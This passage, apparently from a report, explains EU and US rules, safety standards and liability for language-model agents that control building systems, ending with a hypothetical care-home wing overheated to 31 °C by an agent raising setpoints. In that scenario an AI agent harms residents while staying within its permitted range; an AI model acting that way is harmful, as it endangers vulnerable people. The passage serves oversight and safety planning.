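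An engineer then uses the logs to find the cause, corrects it and replays the event with the agent disconnected from the real unit. The agent goes back to only giving advice, perhaps for two weeks that include similar weather, before it can write to the controls again. Someone other than the vendor should approve restoring this access, because the vendor has an interest in declaring the problem solved.

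This works only if the staff can still run the building themselves. CISA warns that relying heavily on AI can weaken manual skills, and recommends training people to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. When the agent is suspended, someone still has to be able to stand under a vent and tell whether it is blowing warm or cold air.

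## What do laws and standards require, and who answers when an agent causes harm?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a binding law specifically for language model agents that control buildings. An agent that controls an ordinary office building will probably fall outside the strictest rules of the EU's AI Act, which don't start to apply until December 2027. If an agent hurts someone, courts will mostly rely on general law about careless conduct and defective products.

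### Which rules are binding?

The table gives the status of the main rules in December 2026. The AI Act dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The other EU dates come from the laws as adopted. A voluntary standard can become binding if a contract, code or regulator requires it.

| Rule | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure | Binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
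| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Binding | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
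| US building and fire codes | Binding where a state or city adopts them | In force, in different editions |
| NIST's OT security guide | Voluntary for private owners | 2023 edition, under revision |
| IEC 62443 (security) and IEC 61508 (functional safety) | Voluntary | In use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety) | Voluntary | Published in 2024 |
| ITU work on the identity of AI agents | No standard yet | First meeting scheduled for November 2026 |

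### When is a building agent high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements, including risk management, automatic logging and human oversight, only to "high-risk" systems. An agent can be high-risk because of how it is used or because it is part of a regulated product.

The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit "supply of heating" to district heating or cooling, where a network serves many buildings, and only if a member state has designated the operator as critical. The AI must also directly protect people or property from physical harm, so software that only improves efficiency doesn't count. An agent that saves energy in one office block is therefore not covered on either ground.

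Data centres need more care because one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is an AI system that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for classifying AI in regulated products as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product must require an independent conformity assessment. AI can be a safety component even if its maker intended it only to save energy. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance may qualify if its failure could release carbon monoxide or start a fire, but software that only optimises a heating schedule doesn't if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill.

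Lifts are on the list of regulated products, and the European Commission gives software that manages door-closing times and obstacle detection as an example of a safety component. An agent that only calls a lift for a visitor, as a passenger's button does, is probably not a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added much of this distinction to the AI Act in July 2026. Software that only handles convenience, automation or performance isn't a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety is, even if its vendor calls it an energy optimiser.

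This still leaves a gap for buildings with vulnerable people. An agent whose failure could overheat a care home endangers health, but it would probably not be classed as high-risk. The home isn't a district heating network, and an ordinary room controller normally doesn't need an independent assessment under the listed product laws.

An agent could instead become high-risk through its secondary tasks. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's summary, *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), high-risk uses at work include assigning tasks and monitoring performance, particularly with data on behaviour. A building agent that ranks technicians by speed before assigning work orders might qualify, as might one that uses badge records to tell a manager who leaves early. By contrast, scanning someone's face when they ask to enter a door isn't high-risk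 "remote" identification, because they take part knowingly.

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Vendors also lack most of the technical standards they would use to show compliance. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October.

A few AI Act duties already apply to ordinary agents. A chat interface for tenants must make clear that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Owners must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendment doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

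### Machinery, cybersecurity and defective products

Chillers and large fans are generally machinery under EU law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the July amendment moved AI safety functions in machines out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for them. The Commission must add matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use AI Act standards to show that they comply, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

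Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their concern is reasonable, but the law will provide some of these protections. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-learning controls to stay within their defined task and allow people to correct them.

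The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include building controllers and gateways. Manufacturers must already report flaws that attackers are exploiting, even in older products. From December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. A controller used for 15 years could still go without updates for most of that time. An agent sold purely as a cloud service may fall outside the act, because the act covers remote processing only as part of a product.

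The new Product Liability Directive may matter most after an accident. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the maker defies a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. Some countries may be late in passing the national laws needed to apply the directive.

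### Codes and negligence in the United States

State AI laws mostly concern matters such as discrimination, chatbots and the developers of the largest models. Building and fire codes matter far more for a building agent because they apply no matter who or what sends the command. An owner whose agent cuts ventilation below a legal minimum can't excuse the breach by blaming the software.

Product listings also limit which controls an owner can rely on for safety. UL 60730, a US standard for automatic controls based on an international one, divides control functions into three classes. Class A functions should not be relied on for safety, class B functions prevent unsafe operation, and class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. An ordinary room thermostat is typically class A, so its listing does not support relying on it to protect frail residents. Changing the software in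 listed safety equipment may also invalidate the listing.

If someone is hurt, the usual claim is negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. In many states, breaking a safety code is strong evidence of negligence or establishes it.

Following the code or common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm after their tugboats missed weather warnings. An appeals court held the tugs' owner liable for not providing working radios, although most tug owners didn't provide them either. A lawyer could similarly argue that a reasonable building owner would have installed a cheap independent temperature alarm.

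Voluntary guidance can influence a legal case as evidence of what reasonable care involves. NIST is revising its operational technology (OT) security guide and planned to publish a draft for comment before the end of 2026. An owner writing a contract now should specify the 2023 edition and name who will review the changes when the new edition is final.

### Standards for security and functional safety

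IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems that also suits buildings. It divides the work among the owner, the integrator and the product maker. The owner groups equipment into zones, controls the connections between them and chooses a target security level for each zone, from 1 for accidental misuse to 4 for skilled attackers with extensive resources. At level 2 and above, the system must identify software as well as people, so an agent should have its own identity.

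Such measures can stop an intruder from sending a command, but they don't show that an authorised command is safe. Functional safety deals with that problem.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliably they must work. At the lowest of its four levels, a continuously operating function may fail dangerously at most about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years. For software, designers must also specify exactly what the function has to do, test it against that specification and control every later change.

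A language model fits poorly with this process because no document fully specifies its behaviour, its answers can vary, and its supplier may update it. Testing alone can't solve this, since ruling out rare mistakes could take decades of decisions without an error. The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at every level except the lowest. The safety function should therefore be in a conventional device.

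ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by how well existing safety methods can cover it and how closely it is involved in a safety function. Language models probably belong in the class for which no adequate methods exist yet. The report also covers AI that is outside a safety function but can still affect it, as when an agent's commands make a freezestat trip more often. TR 5469 is only a technical report, but a planned follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to turn its ideas into requirements.

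The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is working on ways for people and other software to tell which agent is acting and on whose authority. It announced a focus group on this in July 2026, with its first two meetings scheduled for Paris in November and Geneva in January 2027, according to *What ITU’s New Trust Framework for Agentic AI Means for Building Automation*. The article argues that the work matters because "Buildings are critical infrastructure". That is too broad as a legal statement, since the EU's category excludes most offices, but the work could make it easier to tell an agent's commands from the supervisory server's in a controller's log.

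### A care-home wing at 31 °C

Suppose a care home uses an agent to reduce its electricity costs. On a hot Saturday in August, the supply air in one wing is at 13 °C, every room's damper is fully open and the rooms are at 26 °C. At 14:00 the agent starts raising the supply-air setpoint by 1 °C every 15 minutes. The gateway accepts each step because the permitted setpoint range is 12 °C to 18 °C, and the setpoint reaches 18 °C at 15:00.

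The rooms can't get any more air, so each extra degree in the supply air eventually adds about a degree to the rooms (ignoring humidity and heat through the walls). By evening the rooms are at about 31 °C. An alarm email has been unread in the facility manager's inbox since they passed 28 °C. At 20:00 a carer finds a resident with heatstroke.

Nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. The resident's family would probably sue the **owner** first, assuming it also runs the home, because it is directly responsible for the residents' care. The owner can hire others to run the equipment, but it generally can't transfer that responsibility to them. In the US, federal rules require nursing homes certified after 1 October 1990 to stay between 71 °F and 81 °F (about 22 °C to 27 °C), so 31 °C would be a clear breach even though the gateway approved the command.

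The facility manager might be liable for ignoring the alarm. But if the contract covered alarms only on weekdays, the owner had left the home without cover at weekends.

The **integrator** would struggle to defend itself if it copied the 12 °C to 18 °C range from an office project. It should have asked who lived in the building and tested what happened on a hot day with the dampers fully open. Its best defence would be a document showing that the owner refused its recommendations for a lower limit and a separate room alarm.

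The **BAS maker** has a stronger defence because its controller carried out a valid command correctly. It could still be liable if a high-temperature alarm built into its product failed or if it sold the agent under its own name.

The **model supplier** is probably the hardest to hold liable. It didn't choose the limits, and the model may have followed its instructions. A claim would be stronger if the supplier had marketed the model for care homes, or had changed it without the notice it promised. In the EU, the new directive lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective software component. US courts have been less consistent about whether software is a product.

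#### What the contracts should settle

Several parties may share the blame, and contracts affect who finally pays. For example, a court might award a family $1 million and assign 50% of the fault to the owner, 35% to the integrator and 15% to the facility manager. In some US states, the family could collect the whole amount from the owner, which would then try to recover the other parties' shares from them. If the integrator's contract caps its liability to the owner at its annual fee of $40,000, the owner could be left paying $310,000 of the integrator's $350,000 share.

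Voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD’s ACSC, the US and Australian cyber agencies, tells owners to define each party's role. For this home, the contracts should specify:

- who approves the temperature limits for each season, and for which residents;
- who receives alarms at night and at weekends, and how quickly they must respond;
- how much notice the owner gets before the model changes, and who tests the new version;
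- who pays if a resident is hurt, and how much insurance each party must carry;
- who keeps the logs and must hand them over after an accident.

The owner should also read the insurance policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

If the agent were high-risk under the AI Act, its provider and the model supplier would have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. For an agent that isn't high-risk, the integrator has to negotiate these terms itself, preferably before signing the contract.

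#### Which records would decide the case?

| Question | Record needed | Whose liability it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent or a person change the setpoint? | Gateway log with a separate identity for the agent | Owner and integrator |
| Who chose 18 °C as the limit? | Signed list of limits and earlier versions | Owner and integrator |
| Who received the alarm, and when? | Alarm delivery and response log | Facility manager |
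| Did a model update change the agent's behaviour? | Model version, prompts and test results | Integrator and model supplier |
| Did the sensors and dampers work? | Readings recorded directly from the equipment | BAS maker |

The clocks on these systems need to agree, or nobody may be able to show whether the alarm came before or after the last setpoint change. On the day of the accident, the owner should also ask every party to preserve its records. A family may have years to sue, but a cloud supplier may delete prompts within weeks, and the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, even for high-risk systems.
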